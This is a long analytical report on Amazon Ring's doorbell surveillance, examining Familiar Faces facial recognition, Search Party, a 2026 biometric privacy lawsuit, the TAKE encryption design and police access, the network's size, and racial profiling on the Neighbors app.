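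A better defence might come from *Zellmer v. Meta*, a 2024 case about a man who had no Facebook account but appeared in his friends' photos. A federal appeals court ruled against him because the numbers Facebook had computed from his face could not identify him. Ring could argue the same about an unnamed courier. But the courier would have a stronger case than Zellmer had, because Facebook did not keep those numbers, while Ring keeps a New Face so that it can recognise the person next time, and the homeowner can add a name at any moment.

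### The 2026 class action

Familiar Faces isn't available in Illinois, so no jury there has considered these questions about Ring. The first big test is in Amazon's home state, where Charles Sigwalt, a Virginia resident, sued Amazon and Ring on 1 June 2026 in the federal court for the Western District of Washington. In the complaint, *Sigwalt v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2026), he alleges that the feature collected his face data without his knowledge when he visited friends and relatives. He wants to represent everyone in the United States whose face data the feature has collected, and a separate group for Virginia.

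Most of Sigwalt's claims rest on Virginia law. He accuses the companies of unfair business practices, of using people's pictures for trade without written consent, and of examining identifying information by computer without authority. He also claims intrusion upon seclusion, the common law wrong of prying into someone's private affairs. Press reports, including *Amazon’s Ring Doorbell Hit With $5 Million Lawsuit Over Facial Recognition Feature* (Prenon, 2026), called it a $5 million lawsuit. That figure is only the minimum for bringing this kind of class action in federal court, and his lawyers say the damages would "far exceed" it.

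Amazon declined to comment at the time. The plaintiffs have since amended the complaint, and the case is now *Ortega v. Amazon*, before Judge Kymberly Evanson, according to Hagens Berman, one of the plaintiffs' law firms. In September, Amazon and Ring asked the court to dismiss it. According to *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit* (Kimery, 2026), they argued that the plaintiffs have not shown that Ring processed their own faces, and that they cannot use broader state laws to create biometric claims that lawmakers did not authorise. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request by early December.

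The first reason rests on a real gap, because Sigwalt's original complaint gives no date, address or camera. He could ask his friends whether they had turned the feature on, but a courier who calls at a hundred houses a day could not realistically ask at each one. Ring doesn't tell visitors that it has scanned them. The plaintiffs object to this, and it also makes it hard for them to prove that they were scanned.

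Amazon's second reason may be more dangerous for the plaintiffs. Virginia's data protection act requires consent before a company processes sensitive data, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Sigwalt tried to get around this by treating a breach of that act as a breach of the state's consumer protection law. The data protection act's definition of biometric data also excludes data generated from a photograph or video recording, which seems to describe a doorbell's faceprint. If the case fails on these grounds, it would leave largely open whether Familiar Faces is lawful in states with stronger laws.

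Google faces a similar suit over its Nest cameras, also from Virginia residents, in a federal court in California (Law360's *Google Faces Privacy Suit Over Nest Cam's Face Detection*).

### What a search for people would need

To build the combination that the EFF predicted in its Super Bowl post, Ring would have to change four things.

| | Now | In a neighbourhood search for a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
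| Matching model | Search Party's model matches dogs; Familiar Faces has one for human faces | Ring would use the face model in Search Party |
| Whose face list | Each owner's own library | A photo of the wanted person, checked against recordings from many accounts |
| Consent settings | Owners must turn Familiar Faces on, but Search Party is on unless they turn it off | One setting would have to cover both |
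| Policy | Ring promises that it never shares face data outside the account | Ring would have to drop or rewrite the promise |

The first two changes look like ordinary engineering for a company that already runs both features. Ring wouldn't need to open customers' face libraries. It could accept a photo of the wanted person, as it now does for a dog, and make new faceprints from the video it stores.

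Such a search would probably cover few cameras if owners had to turn it on, but it could cover most paying customers' outdoor cameras if Ring turned it on for them, as it did with Search Party. The EFF asked whether Ring would promise to keep Familiar Faces off by default. Ring made no such promise, replying only that customers "have control over whether they want to turn on familiar faces", but the feature was still off by default a year later.

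Range is a harder obstacle to overcome, and the EFF gives it too little weight. The group warned in its 2025 post that where enough cameras recognise faces, one click could reveal everywhere a person had been. Ring's current doorbells could show only which doors someone had come up to, because they would lose the person on the pavement in between. A list of doors could still reveal a lot about a burglar, an abusive ex-partner's target or an immigration suspect. Errors would also matter more than they do with dogs, because a false match could send an angry neighbour or a police officer after the wrong person. Ring says it tests its face models across gender, ethnicity and age, but has published no error rates.

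A search for a person wouldn't necessarily need face recognition. Ring's Video Search lets owners search their own clips by typing a description. If Ring extended it to neighbours' cameras, someone might search for a man in a red jacket. This could work at distances where face recognition fails, and without what most laws call biometric data. The EFF concentrates on faces, but a search by description could be easier to build and to defend in court.

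### The leaked email

The best evidence that Ring wants Search Party to do more than find dogs is an email Siminoff sent to staff in early October 2025, shortly after the feature's launch. 404 Media reported that Ring would expand Search Party, or features like it, to "zero out crime in neighborhoods", but the email itself is less definite. In the longer passages in Biometric Update's *Ring expands Search Party function from lost dogs to broader surveillance*, Siminoff wrote that the foundation Ring had created with Search Party would become one of its most important pieces of technology. He described "a future where we are able to zero out crime in neighborhoods" and said there were "so many things to do to get there".

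Ring has not disputed that the email is real. A spokesperson said Siminoff writes such emails "knowing they may be shared externally", according to TechRadar's *Ring says its leaked plan to 'zero out crime in neighborhoods'*. Android Authority reported that the company said he meant the broad, long-term potential of several customer-controlled features working together.

That explanation is plausible, but if the foundation of Search Party is to help eliminate crime, Ring will have to use it to look for people, or at least for their cars and belongings, and not just for dogs. The email is good evidence that Siminoff saw dogs as a beginning, but it doesn't reliably show what he would do next. The quoted passages don't mention face recognition, and they express a founder's hopes rather than a product plan.

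Siminoff's statement has become more definite as others have repeated it. Krishnamoorthi (2026), a member of Congress from Illinois, wrote to Siminoff in February that Siminoff had reportedly told employees Search Party or similar features "would be expanded" to zero out crime. That wording is 404 Media's summary, not Siminoff's own. Krishnamoorthi's point that the recordings Search Party scans also include people is better supported.

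### How much Ring's denials are worth

Ring repeated its denials after the email leaked, and again they covered only what the software does today. It told TechRadar that Search Party uses technology built specifically to detect dogs and "does not process human biometrics or track people". This is probably true, because a model trained on dog videos would be useless for telling human faces apart, but the company already has a model for faces.

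The EFF asked whether Ring would be technically able to identify every camera that had detected a particular person's face if police compelled it to, and whether Amazon had discussed this with police. Ring replied only "No," without making clear whether it was answering both questions. The EFF took the reply as a statement about Ring's technical ability "at least for now", which seems right.

Ring's other answers help explain how that could be true even though the company keeps all the faceprints on its own servers. It mentioned "database isolation" among its security measures, which presumably means that the software for one account can't search another's faces. This protects against a careless employee or a quick police request, but it is a design choice that Ring could change. Comparing two faceprints is easy if the same model made both, and there is no obvious reason for Ring to use different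 models for different customers.

Ring has stronger reasons to hold back than its own statements. It already keeps Familiar Faces out of Illinois and Texas, and a search across many accounts would be much harder to present as something each homeowner does for themselves. An advertisement about dogs has also already hurt its reputation.

The EFF is right that Ring has most of the parts for a neighbourhood search for faces, and that its founder wants to use Search Party's technology against crime. But nobody has produced evidence that Ring is building or testing such a search. The EFF's prediction is a reasonable warning that Ring could build one fairly quickly if it changed its mind, but it is still a guess that Ring will do so.

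### The Minnesota bills

Five Minnesota bills predate the advertisement, although Stromberg, a student, presents them in *The “Search Party” Backfire* as the state's "rapid legislative response" to it. All five date from the 2025 session. The most relevant, SF 1120, entered the state senate on 6 February 2025, a year before the Super Bowl, according to FastDemocracy's *SF 1120* (2025). At most, the advertisement gave the bills' sponsors, Senators Erin Maye Quade and Eric Lucero, a good moment to promote them in March 2026.

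Four of the bills are unrelated to cameras and deal with children's access to chatbots, health insurers' use of AI, prices set by algorithms, and telling consumers when they are talking to an AI. SF 1120 would ban reverse warrants, in which police start from a place or a search term instead of a suspect. For example, police might demand data on every device in an area or on everyone who searched for a certain phrase. People whose data the government obtained unlawfully could sue for $1,000 per violation.

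A police demand for every camera that had recorded a certain face might resemble a reverse warrant, but whether the ban would cover it would depend on how courts read "reverse-location". The state's Bureau of Criminal Apprehension opposed the bill, warning of "extensive negative consequences" for solving complex crimes. On 9 March 2026 a senate committee set the bill aside without approving it. The legislature ended its session that spring (CBS News' *Minnesota legislative session ends with no House vote on gun reform bill* (2026)), and SF 1120 does not appear to have become law. Even if it had, it would have restricted only the government, so Ring could still have let one neighbour search for another.

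## Who holds the keys, and what Ring can still hand over

Search Party and Familiar Faces work because Ring's servers can read customers' video. For the same reason, Ring can give that video to police who have a warrant. Ring has encrypted recordings for years, but by default it holds the keys.

Those settings encrypt video "in transit" and "at rest". Encryption in transit scrambles the video between the camera and Amazon's servers, so an eavesdropper on the network can't watch it. Encryption at rest scrambles the stored copy, so someone who stole a disk from the data centre couldn't play it. Ring can still unscramble a recording whenever a feature needs to process it.

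With end-to-end encryption (E2EE), only the owner's devices hold the keys. Ring still stores the video and sends it to the owner's phone, but can't decrypt it. The FTC order limits staff access to videos, but those limits work only if Ring enforces them. E2EE would protect a video even without that enforcement.

### The EFF's campaign for end-to-end encryption

In February 2020 the EFF (2020) proposed a technical scheme for end-to-end encryption between Ring doorbells and their owners' devices, so that police would have to serve warrants on owners instead of on Ring. Ring announced that September that it would add end-to-end encryption, and released a preview in January 2021. By then the company was also under pressure from its customers. VentureBeat reported that dozens had sued, alleging death threats, racial slurs and blackmail after hackers got into their cameras.

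When an owner set up Ring's end-to-end encryption (E2EE), their phone created the keys and passed a public key to the camera over a local Wi-Fi connection. A public key can encrypt a file but not decrypt it, so the camera could encrypt each video before sending it over the internet, and only the owner's devices could open it. The EFF thought the scheme "may be close to a best-practice implementation", provided that Ring's software matched the published design and that the company kept no other way into the footage. Customers can't easily check either condition. Ring also updates its cameras' software automatically, as the Mozilla Foundation points out, so customers have to trust the company to some extent even with E2EE.

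Jeffrey reports in *Ring's end-to-end encryption goes live in the US* that E2EE left preview in the United States in July 2021. At first it covered only wired products. Ring later began adding wireless ones, according to TechRadar's *Ring finally adds end-to-end encryption to wireless cameras, but there's a catch*, but E2EE remained optional.

The EFF (2024) asked again for E2EE by default when Ring closed its police request tool. The month before the Super Bowl advertisement, the EFF (2026) launched "Encrypt It Already", a campaign pressing Meta, Apple, Google, Bluesky, Telegram and Ring to deliver encryption they had announced, build encryption they lacked and turn on by default any they already had. Ring already had E2EE, so the EFF wanted it turned on by default.

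The default matters because few people change their settings. The Mozilla Foundation says Ring's end-to-end encryption is "buried" behind a setting that most customers won't know exists. Ring does not appear to have published how many people use the encryption.

### What owners lose with E2EE

Users who turned on E2EE have had to give up many convenient features. *Using legacy video end-to-end encryption (E2EE)*, Ring's help page for the version it has since replaced, lists 22 features that stop working, including Person Detection, Video Search, Familiar Faces, round-the-clock recording and watching the camera on an Amazon Echo Show.

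Some of these losses are unavoidable. Person Detection, Video Search and Familiar Faces run on Ring's servers, which can't analyze video without decrypting it. But round-the-clock recording never required Ring to see the video, and it works under the new version of E2EE, so at least some of the losses came from the way Ring had built E2EE.

The new version still removes Shared Users, the feature that gives a partner or housemate their own access to a camera. The removal seems unnecessary. Under Ring's new default, a shared user's phone holds its own keys, which doesn't appear to require that Ring be able to decrypt the video. In its announcement, Ring explains only that access under E2EE is "limited by design". Couples who want both E2EE and the doorbell on two phones may have to share one login.

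Ring has a fair reason not to make E2EE the default, because many customers would lose alerts and searches they pay for. But that reason is weaker because E2EE also disables some features that don't require Ring to see the video.

### How Throw Away the Key Encryption works

In August 2026 Ring announced a different default, Throw Away the Key Encryption (TAKE). Ring can still open a customer's video under TAKE, but after 24 hours it needs a key from the owner's app. CyberInsider, a security news site, said this is not end-to-end encryption. Ring describes the design in its white paper, *Throw Away the Key Encryption* (2026).

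Each camera has a group whose members can work out the keys to its video. The members are the camera, the owner's phones, tablets and browsers, any shared users, and a "cloud member" that represents Ring. Ring built this system on Messaging Layer Security, a published standard for encryption among groups of devices. The cloud member can read video but cannot add devices or change the group's rules, and only the owner's app or browser can add or remove it. When an owner turns on end-to-end encryption, the app removes the cloud member, and Ring can no longer work out the keys to new recordings.

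The members use the group's shared secret to derive a key for each day. They use the daily key to derive a key for each hour, and the hourly key to derive a key for each five minutes, which encrypts the video. A camera can therefore use 288 five-minute keys a day, and a thief who got one could open at most five minutes of footage.

Ring keeps its copy of the secrets in an enclave, an isolated part of Amazon's cloud that has no permanent storage and that no operator can log in to. The enclave can unlock the secrets only after a check confirms that it is running the exact software Ring approved. When a feature needs to examine a clip, such as to decide whether a moving shape is a person, the enclave releases the five-minute key to the service that runs the feature. The service decrypts the video, analyses it and wipes the key from its memory.

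Decryption takes place outside the enclave, so the strongest protection covers the main secrets but not the pictures. Ring is exploring whether to run these services inside enclaves too, which would be a significant improvement.

When a key turns 24 hours old, the enclave runs the secret used to derive it through a one-way function, which computers can't feasibly reverse. It stores the result and discards the original secret. Ring can still derive newer keys from the stored result, but not the expired ones. It also keeps no backups of the database, so there should be no old copy to restore.

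The owner's devices keep the keys. When an owner plays an older clip, the app sends Ring the key so that Ring can adjust the video quality to the connection, and Ring deletes the key afterwards. The app can also temporarily share keys with Ring when an owner turns on a feature that needs to analyse old recordings. According to the white paper, Ring's servers can't make the app send a key. But each time an owner plays an old clip this way, Ring can briefly open it again. Under E2EE the phone plays the clip without Ring's help, so the benefit of sending the key is smoother playback.

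Ring compares TAKE to lending a handyman a house key "only for as long as the job takes". The comparison fits the keys the app lends, but not the first 24 hours, when Ring can derive the key to every recording without asking the owner each time.

Some older cameras can't do the encryption themselves, and their owners can't choose E2EE. Ring encrypts video from these cameras when it reaches the cloud, using keys that the enclave manages, and writes that "the result is the same". That is roughly true once the video is in storage, but the owners must also trust Ring with readable video as it arrives.

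### One clip and two warrants

Suppose a doorbell under TAKE records a man on a porch at 10:02 on a Monday night. The owner has a subscription, so Ring stores the clip.

| Time | Age of the clip | What happens | Who has the key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday, 10:02 pm | 0 | The doorbell encrypts the clip and uploads it; Ring's alert service gets the key, detects a person and notifies the owner | The owner and Ring |
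| Tuesday, 8 am | 10 hours | Police serve Ring with a warrant | The owner and Ring |
| Tuesday, shortly after 10 pm | 24 hours | Ring destroys its copy of the key | The owner |
| Wednesday, 2 pm | 40 hours | Police serve another warrant | The owner |
| The following Monday | A week | The owner plays the clip, and the app lends Ring the key | The owner, and Ring briefly |

In its *Law Enforcement Legal Process Guidelines*, Ring now tells police that it can access only videos that neither TAKE nor end-to-end encryption protects. The previous version mentioned only the need for a subscription. According to Gizmodo's *Ring Says Its New Encryption System Could Make It Harder for Police*, Ring's privacy page says the company can provide only "non-video information, such as basic subscriber information" for protected accounts. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that Ring would also hand over the encrypted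 video files.

| | Warrant after 10 hours | Warrant after 40 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old default: what police get | The video | The video |
| TAKE: what police get, according to Ring | Account information and an encrypted file | Account information and an encrypted file |
| TAKE: does Ring still have a key? | Yes | No |
| E2EE: what police get, according to Ring | Account information and an encrypted file | Account information and an encrypted file |

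Ring's answer makes sense after 40 hours but not after 10. On Tuesday morning, Ring still has the key, and its software may already have used it to analyze video of the man on the porch. The guidelines contain no exception for this period, and they contradict Ring's white paper, which describes using the keys to process video.

Ring may mean that it has no way to use the key for police. The enclave is supposed to release keys only for features active on the customer's account, and answering a warrant isn't one of them. An employee couldn't simply log in and copy a key. But Ring writes the enclave's software and decides which services can request keys, so it could presumably build a service that decrypts video for police. Ring's guidelines don't address whether a court could order it to do so.

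The same uncertainty affects requests to preserve evidence. Ring promises to preserve information for up to 90 days after a lawful request. If police asked on Tuesday morning, Ring could save the encrypted file, but the white paper describes no way to save the key with it, so by Wednesday Ring would be unable to open the video.

Most warrants will probably arrive after the 24-hour window has closed. Police have to identify the camera, convince a judge and serve the warrant through Amazon's online system. Ring warns that checking a new user's credentials there can take at least two business days, so an officer without an account would usually miss the window.

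Police are most likely to want video within hours in an emergency. Ring still reserves the right to respond to urgent requests immediately, and its guidelines still describe notifying owners "after disclosing video". This could apply to cameras that TAKE doesn't yet cover. For cameras under TAKE, either Ring has given up emergency disclosures, even when someone's life is in danger, or its guidelines are wrong that it can't open the video. Ring should state whether it can open video from these cameras.

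An encrypted file is useful to police only if they can find a key elsewhere. They can ask the owner or seek a warrant for the owner's phone. The EFF had always wanted police to go to the owner. Ring's app may also store recovery keys in Apple's iCloud Keychain or in Google Drive for customers who lose their phones. Ring's white paper doesn't explain whether the copy in Google Drive is separately encrypted, so it is unclear whether police could get a usable key from Google.

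### Search Party and Familiar Faces under TAKE

The white paper does not mention Search Party or Familiar Faces by name. Ring promises that TAKE will preserve "the full set of Ring features", though some may not be compatible until the rollout is complete. Familiar Faces did not work under the older E2EE, so it almost certainly needs Ring to have a key. Search Party has to examine recordings for a dog, so it must need Ring to have a key too.

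Ring says it uses keys only for features active on the customer's account. Egypt Independent reported this as a promise to use the keys "with a customer's approval". But Search Party is on by default, so Ring may count it as active on the cameras of people who have never heard of it.

But TAKE could limit how far back a Search Party goes. If Ring applies the rules in its white paper, it can't scan a neighbour's recordings from last week unless the neighbour's app supplies the keys. That would be a much tighter limit than the 180 days Ring can store footage.

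But Ring may not need to scan the video again. During the first 24 hours, its software can turn a dog or a face into a series of numbers, or write a description of what happened. The white paper covers video encryption, but Ring doesn't explain there whether these results disappear with the key. At least some of the results for Familiar Faces must last longer, because the feature couldn't recognise a weekly visitor if it lost the faceprint after 24 hours.

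TAKE is therefore a weak protection against the search for people that the EFF predicted. Ring would have to decrypt new footage to see who was in it, which it can already do for a day. If it kept the resulting faceprints in a form its servers could read, it could compare them months later without opening any video. Police with a warrant might also ask for the faceprints or written descriptions, which Ring's promise to provide only "non-video information" doesn't clearly exclude.

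### What else TAKE leaves exposed

TAKE does not cover clips that owners share with others. Ring excludes videos shared through Neighbors or a link, and footage sent to other companies is subject to those companies' own security. A clip that an owner gives police through Community Requests therefore goes to Axon Evidence in a form police can watch, and deleting Ring's key does not affect that copy.

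Changing the encryption setting affects only new recordings. A customer who stores video for 180 days and switches to TAKE or E2EE today could still have readable recordings on Ring's servers for almost six months, unless they delete them.

Ring also keeps information such as the time of each recording outside the encryption, because it needs this to find the clip an owner asks for. But a list of times when a doorbell recorded someone could suggest when a household came and went, even if nobody could see the pictures. Ring's guidelines include "service usage information" among the data it may give police, but don't make clear whether that covers recording times.

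### "Speed bump" or "victory"

In the EFF article *Cold TAKE*, published on 11 September, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) acknowledged that Ring was trying to reduce the amount of video available to the company, and so potentially to police. But in their view, TAKE "might technically add a speed bump" to accessing full video content, and falls far short of the privacy people should demand from a doorbell or security camera.

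Fight for the Future was much more enthusiastic. Its Halloween advisory called TAKE "a big security improvement" and a victory for everyone who had campaigned against Ring, but warned that the first 24 hours left an opening for hackers and Ring employees as well as police.

The groups agree that the remedy is E2EE by default. They differ mainly in what they compare TAKE with. Fight for the Future compares it with the old default, under which Ring could open a recording for as long as the company stored it. The EFF compares it with E2EE, which Ring has offered for five years and which prevents the company from ever opening the recording.

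The EFF's term "speed bump" understates the protection for footage more than a day old. An officer who brings Ring a warrant on Wednesday for Monday's clip should get no viewable video from the company, however long the officer waits. Police lose this access even when owners never open their settings. For the first day, the EFF's description is fair and may even overstate the protection, since nothing slows down the features that analyse each recording as it arrives.

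Fight for the Future's warning about hackers applies less to stolen passwords under TAKE. In the 2019 break-ins, a stolen password was often enough to watch someone's camera. With TAKE, an intruder who has only the password can sign in but can't view encrypted video, because their device has no key. This protection lasts beyond the first 24 hours and may prove to be one of TAKE's most useful effects.

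When an owner moves to TAKE, though, Ring's system offers keys to every device already signed in to the account, so the owner doesn't have to add each one by hand. This leaves a gap, because a former partner who never logged out of an old tablet could receive keys too. Owners can check the list of devices in the app and remove any they don't recognise, but they have to think to do it.

The warning about employees also overstates what the design lets them do. Staff should not be able to browse recordings as they could in 2017, because the enclave has no operator login and Ring logs each release of a key. But Ring can still change the services that decrypt the video, and the white paper cites no independent audit of them. Customers still rely on Ring's account of its system, as they did when the EFF praised its end-to-end encryption in 2021.

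### How far the rollout has gone

TAKE protects only some Ring cameras so far. Ring began introducing it in phases in September 2026, notifying customers when they can enrol, and plans to make it the default worldwide for customers with or without a subscription. PPC Land, a marketing news site, noted that the announcement gave no completion date. In October, Fight for the Future described the rollout as just beginning, and Ring does not appear to have announced its completion by early December.

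Until a camera moves to TAKE, Ring can still open its stored recordings under the old default and hand them to police in response to a warrant. Owners can check "Video Encryption" in the app's Control Center to see which cameras have moved.

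## Whether "largest", "panopticon" and "no one safer" are true

TAKE limits what Ring can see through each camera. Three other criticisms concern the whole network: that it is the largest in American history, that it is a panopticon, and that it makes no one safer. Only the safety claim comes from the EFF's Super Bowl post. Futurism credited the other two to the EFF, probably by mistake, but both are worth checking whoever made them.

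### How many cameras Ring has

Ring does not appear to publish the number of its cameras in use in the United States. For the *New York Times* article *Who's Watching Your Porch?* (2020), Herrman asked how many devices the company had sold, and a spokesperson replied only that Ring had "millions of users".

In a January 2026 interview at CES, an electronics trade show in Las Vegas, Siminoff said Ring had deployed more than 100 million cameras, according to TBPN Digest's *Ring founder Jamie Siminoff* (2026). That total is worldwide and may include cameras that people have since unplugged or replaced, so it is a poor guide to the size of the American network.

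Politico estimated in 2023 that 10 million American households had Ring cameras, as Ashour reports in *Surveillance At Your Front Door* (2026). Scientific American's *Do Video Doorbells Really Prevent Crime?* gave a similar figure of more than 10 million doorbell owners, without naming a source. The number of cameras must be higher, because many homes have several. Ed Dorini, a Los Angeles homeowner interviewed in The Markup's *Accidental Spies* (2023), had ten.

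Ownership surveys cover every brand, and their results differ. Reviews.org asked 1,000 American adults and found that 39% of households had a video doorbell and a third had an outdoor smart camera, according to PetaPixel's *39% of Americans Now Have a Video Doorbell at Home* (2026). Parks Associates' *Cameras at the Crossroads* puts doorbell ownership at 27% of homes with internet access, or about 33 million homes. A random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, which is too small to explain the gap. Reviews.org and Parks Associates probably reached different kinds of people or asked different questions.

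Parks ranks Ring first, ahead of ADT, Google Nest, Blink and several others. If only a third of those 33 million homes had a Ring doorbell, that would be 11 million homes, which fits Politico's estimate. A reasonable guess is that Ring has cameras at somewhat more than ten million American homes.

Older figures are outsiders' estimates of Ring's growth. In her 2021 *Guardian* article, Bridges cited an estimate that Ring had sold 400,000 devices in December 2019. But people buy a lot of gadgets before Christmas, so December isn't representative of the rest of the year, and some of those devices will have replaced older ones.

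Gizmodo reporters trying to locate Ring cameras in 2019 examined the data that the Neighbors app sends and receives, and found hidden coordinates attached to every post. *Ring's Hidden Data Let Us Map Amazon's Sprawling Home Surveillance Network* used nearly 65,800 posts covering 500 days, from an area of nine square miles in each of 15 cities. The reporters picked out the posts that seemed to come from Ring cameras and estimated that they had located up to 20,000 cameras. Los Angeles had 5,016, or more than 550 per square mile. Dan Calacci, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used posts since 2017 to map 440,000 cameras in more than 1,800 counties.

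Both maps left out owners who had never posted a video, and are now badly out of date. About 7% of American households had a video doorbell in 2018, and at least 18% had one in 2024, according to Parks Associates' *As LA wildfires raged, these residents watched their homes burn*.

Ring's network almost certainly has far more cameras than Flock's. About 6,000 communities use Flock's devices, so Flock would need an average of more than 1,600 cameras in each to reach ten million. But police can search Flock's plate readers across the country, while they can't search Ring's cameras on their own. Public schemes are smaller still. Washington, D.C., has helped pay for 29,919 private cameras of all brands since 2016, according to a 2025 report on the *Private Security Camera Incentive Program* by the city's Office of Victim Services and Justice Grants.

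Ring therefore probably has the largest network of home cameras in the United States. Confirming this would require counts of active cameras from Ring and its main rivals. The words "in history" add little, because hardly anyone had an internet-connected doorbell before 2013.

The claim is much weaker if "civilian surveillance" means surveillance of civilians by anyone. Until 2015 the National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and the records probably covered far more people than Ring's doorbells do.

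### One tower or millions of doorbells

In Bentham's prison, a circle of cells surrounded a central tower. The inmates could see the tower but not the guard inside, so Bentham expected them to behave as if somebody was always watching.

The obvious objection to calling Ring a panopticon is that it has no central observer. Each owner sees only their own property. Police see what owners share, what a court orders Ring to hand over and what Ring discloses in an emergency. *The PET Paradox* (2024), a paper on Amazon's home devices, distinguishes several kinds of surveillance that Ring makes possible, including consumers watching their peers and police watching the public. These watchers have different aims and can't normally see each other's footage.

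Creative Good replies that the blue circles in the Super Bowl advertisement belong to one network that Amazon controls, and that footage goes to Amazon before anyone else gets it. Ng makes a related point using Adrian MacKenzie and Anna Munster's term "platform seeing", the idea that a camera is part of a huge flow of images that software processes together.

This reply is right about the software, because Search Party checks many households' recordings at once, which no owner could do. But Bentham's guard was a person who could look into any cell at will, and nobody at Ring seems able to do that now. If the FTC's allegations are true, every Ring employee could open customers' videos before September 2017, which is the closest Ring came to a panopticon. The FTC order has since restricted employees' access, and TAKE is restricting it further.

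Police once had something closer to a guard's view of where the cameras were, though they still had to ask for the video. Ring used to give its police partners "heat maps" of its devices, and a privacy researcher, Shreyas Gandlur, found that circles appeared around individual cameras when an officer zoomed in far enough. Ring denied that the circles showed customers' true locations. Police lost access to the maps in 2019, according to WBUR's *Ring says police partnerships help solve crimes* (2025).

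Guariglia, speaking to WBUR, made the more modest comparison to a nosy neighbour who is always at the window. In the past, he said, "eventually that neighbor went to sleep or went to the bathroom", but the cameras stay on. This describes Ring better than a prison does, because it allows for millions of separate watchers and shows that constant watching is what is new.

### What people on camera know and do

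Bentham's inmates had to know about the tower, since people don't change their behaviour for a watcher they haven't noticed. Many people filmed by doorbell cameras don't know it. Herrman describes an Amazon delivery driver, Kyle Smith, who danced happily when he found snacks on a porch in Tennessee and learned of the recording only when the video went viral.

Doorbell cameras are easy to miss. *Surveilling Surveillance* (2021) estimated the number of outdoor cameras in 16 large cities from street-level photographs, but it could not count doorbell cameras because neither people nor software could reliably spot such small devices in the images. Someone standing at the door sees the camera much better than it appears in those photographs, but a person across the street may not.

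The panopticon comparison fits delivery workers best. They know that cameras are common on their routes, but they can't tell when a customer is watching, and the customer can get them into trouble. In *At the Digital Doorstep* (2022), Nguyen and Zelickson interviewed delivery drivers and doorbell owners across the United States, focusing on gig workers in Amazon's Flex programme. They found that owners used the cameras to monitor, instruct and punish drivers. Popular Science's *Ring camera surveillance puts new pressure on Amazon gig workers* quotes their phrase for this, "boss behavior".

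Other delivery workers have described the same unease. Herrman quotes a UPS employee who feared householders would mistake him for a thief when he approached a door where parcels were already waiting, and a mail carrier who felt "kind of creeped out" by the recording. Both posted in online forums, so their posts show that some workers feel watched, but not how many.

Interviews are a good way to learn what drivers experience, but they can't support the broader claim, in the summary of Nguyen and Zelickson's report, that monitoring and punishing workers is the cameras' "primary use in practice". That would require a representative survey of how owners use their doorbells, because most owners may never speak to a driver.

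Ashour's interviews with immigrants for *Surveillance At Your Front Door* show that the same person can both watch others and be watched. Sharareh Drury, an Iranian American journalist in California, has relied on security cameras since a kidnapping in her teens, and she had a Ring camera on her front door when the Super Bowl advertisement aired. She told her father, "This isn't about dogs, this is about catching people," and wondered whether to take hers down. The interviews can't be used to estimate how many immigrants feel this way.

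At least one organisation, RAICES, took down the Ring cameras in its offices in 2019. RAICES provides legal services to immigrants in Texas and had bought the cameras after the 2018 attack on a Pittsburgh synagogue by a gunman who had taunted a Jewish refugee charity online. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that RAICES's lawyers no longer trusted Ring not to help police or immigration officers target clients.

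Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union fears a much wider effect, in which children learn to associate being outdoors with being recorded. Gizmodo found that students walking less than a mile from a Washington school to a football pitch would pass at least 13 Ring cameras. That count doesn't test Stanley's prediction about how children will behave, and no study seems to have measured whether people walk, talk or protest differently on streets with many doorbell cameras.

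Thieves often ignore cameras, even though they have the best reason to worry about them. The criminologist Ben Stickle analysed 67 porch videos from YouTube and found that most of the parcel thieves were unfazed, according to Farivar's *Cute videos, but little evidence* (2020), an NBC News investigation that Euronews republished. The evidence is limited because a thief who sees a camera and walks away seldom ends up in a video of a theft. Still, it shows that a camera alone doesn't discipline everyone.

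The word "panopticon" describes a Flex driver's working day fairly well and an ordinary pedestrian's walk much less well. Even for the driver the comparison is imperfect, because a panopticon's single guard can see into every cell, while each Ring owner can see the driver only at their own home.

### Suspicion and race on Neighbors

Owners can do more than watch. On Neighbors they can describe a stranger as suspicious to everyone nearby, and sometimes to the police.

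The main study of this is *The Cop in Your Neighbor's Doorbell* (2022), by Calacci, Jeffrey Shen and Alex Pentland. They analysed about 850,000 public posts by some 650,000 users between October 2016 and February 2020. They looked at which county features predicted heavy use of Neighbors, then examined Los Angeles more closely by sorting posts by topic and running a survey experiment. They found that users often framed people in videos as criminal or suspicious, and that a neighbourhood's racial make-up significantly affected how much its residents posted.

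Their most serious and most tentative finding is "some evidence" that white neighbourhoods bordering non-white areas use Neighbors for racial gatekeeping, which means deciding by race who belongs there. The evidence comes from one city, and from patterns across neighbourhoods, which can't show why an individual owner wrote a post.

Some posts explicitly mention ethnicity. The Markup quotes one from the Sun Valley area of Los Angeles in 2018 that warned of a "Hispanic man with sleeping bag". The man had said he was hiking and used the bag to sit on. Residents told him he didn't belong there, and a neighbour followed him down the street.

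Gizmodo's reporters found 519 explicit references to blackness and 319 to whiteness in the 65,800 posts they collected, or just over 1% in total. Ring told them that moderators remove posts that identify someone only as black or white. The count leaves out posts that only imply race, and it doesn't measure whether race affected which strangers users filmed and reported.

The Markup learned through public records requests that Neighbors had automatically forwarded more than 13,000 posts to LAPD officers in just over two years. In a random sample, over 30% of the posts described no criminal activity, even where users had labelled the post "crime". Fifteen officers received Dorini's complaint about someone dumping rubbish. Ernie Arzu's post about a friend's lost Yorkshire terrier also went to the LAPD. The Markup contacted 24 people whose posts had been forwarded, and none of the three who replied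 had known about the forwarding. Dorini was delighted to find out, while a man named Lenin called it "not cool".

Residents of richer parts of Los Angeles posted about six times as much as residents of poorer parts in 2019. That partly reflects who can afford the cameras, so it doesn't prove that wealthier owners are more suspicious. Los Angeles also may not be typical. The Markup looked at 25 large cities where police had partnered with Ring and found more posting in higher-income neighbourhoods in only four.

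Ring spokesperson Mai Nguyen said that the company "does not tolerate racial profiling", reviews every post before publication and prompts users to check their wording for bias. In 2021 Ring also began requiring users to report actions they had seen or recorded, not just people they found suspicious. Calacci and colleagues' data end before that change, and no later study seems to have tested whether it worked.

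Chris Gilliard told Consumer Reports, in a remark Wilkins quotes, that surveillance is "going to fall earliest and most often on the marginalized". He means people who already face the most repression from law enforcement, such as Black and immigrant communities.

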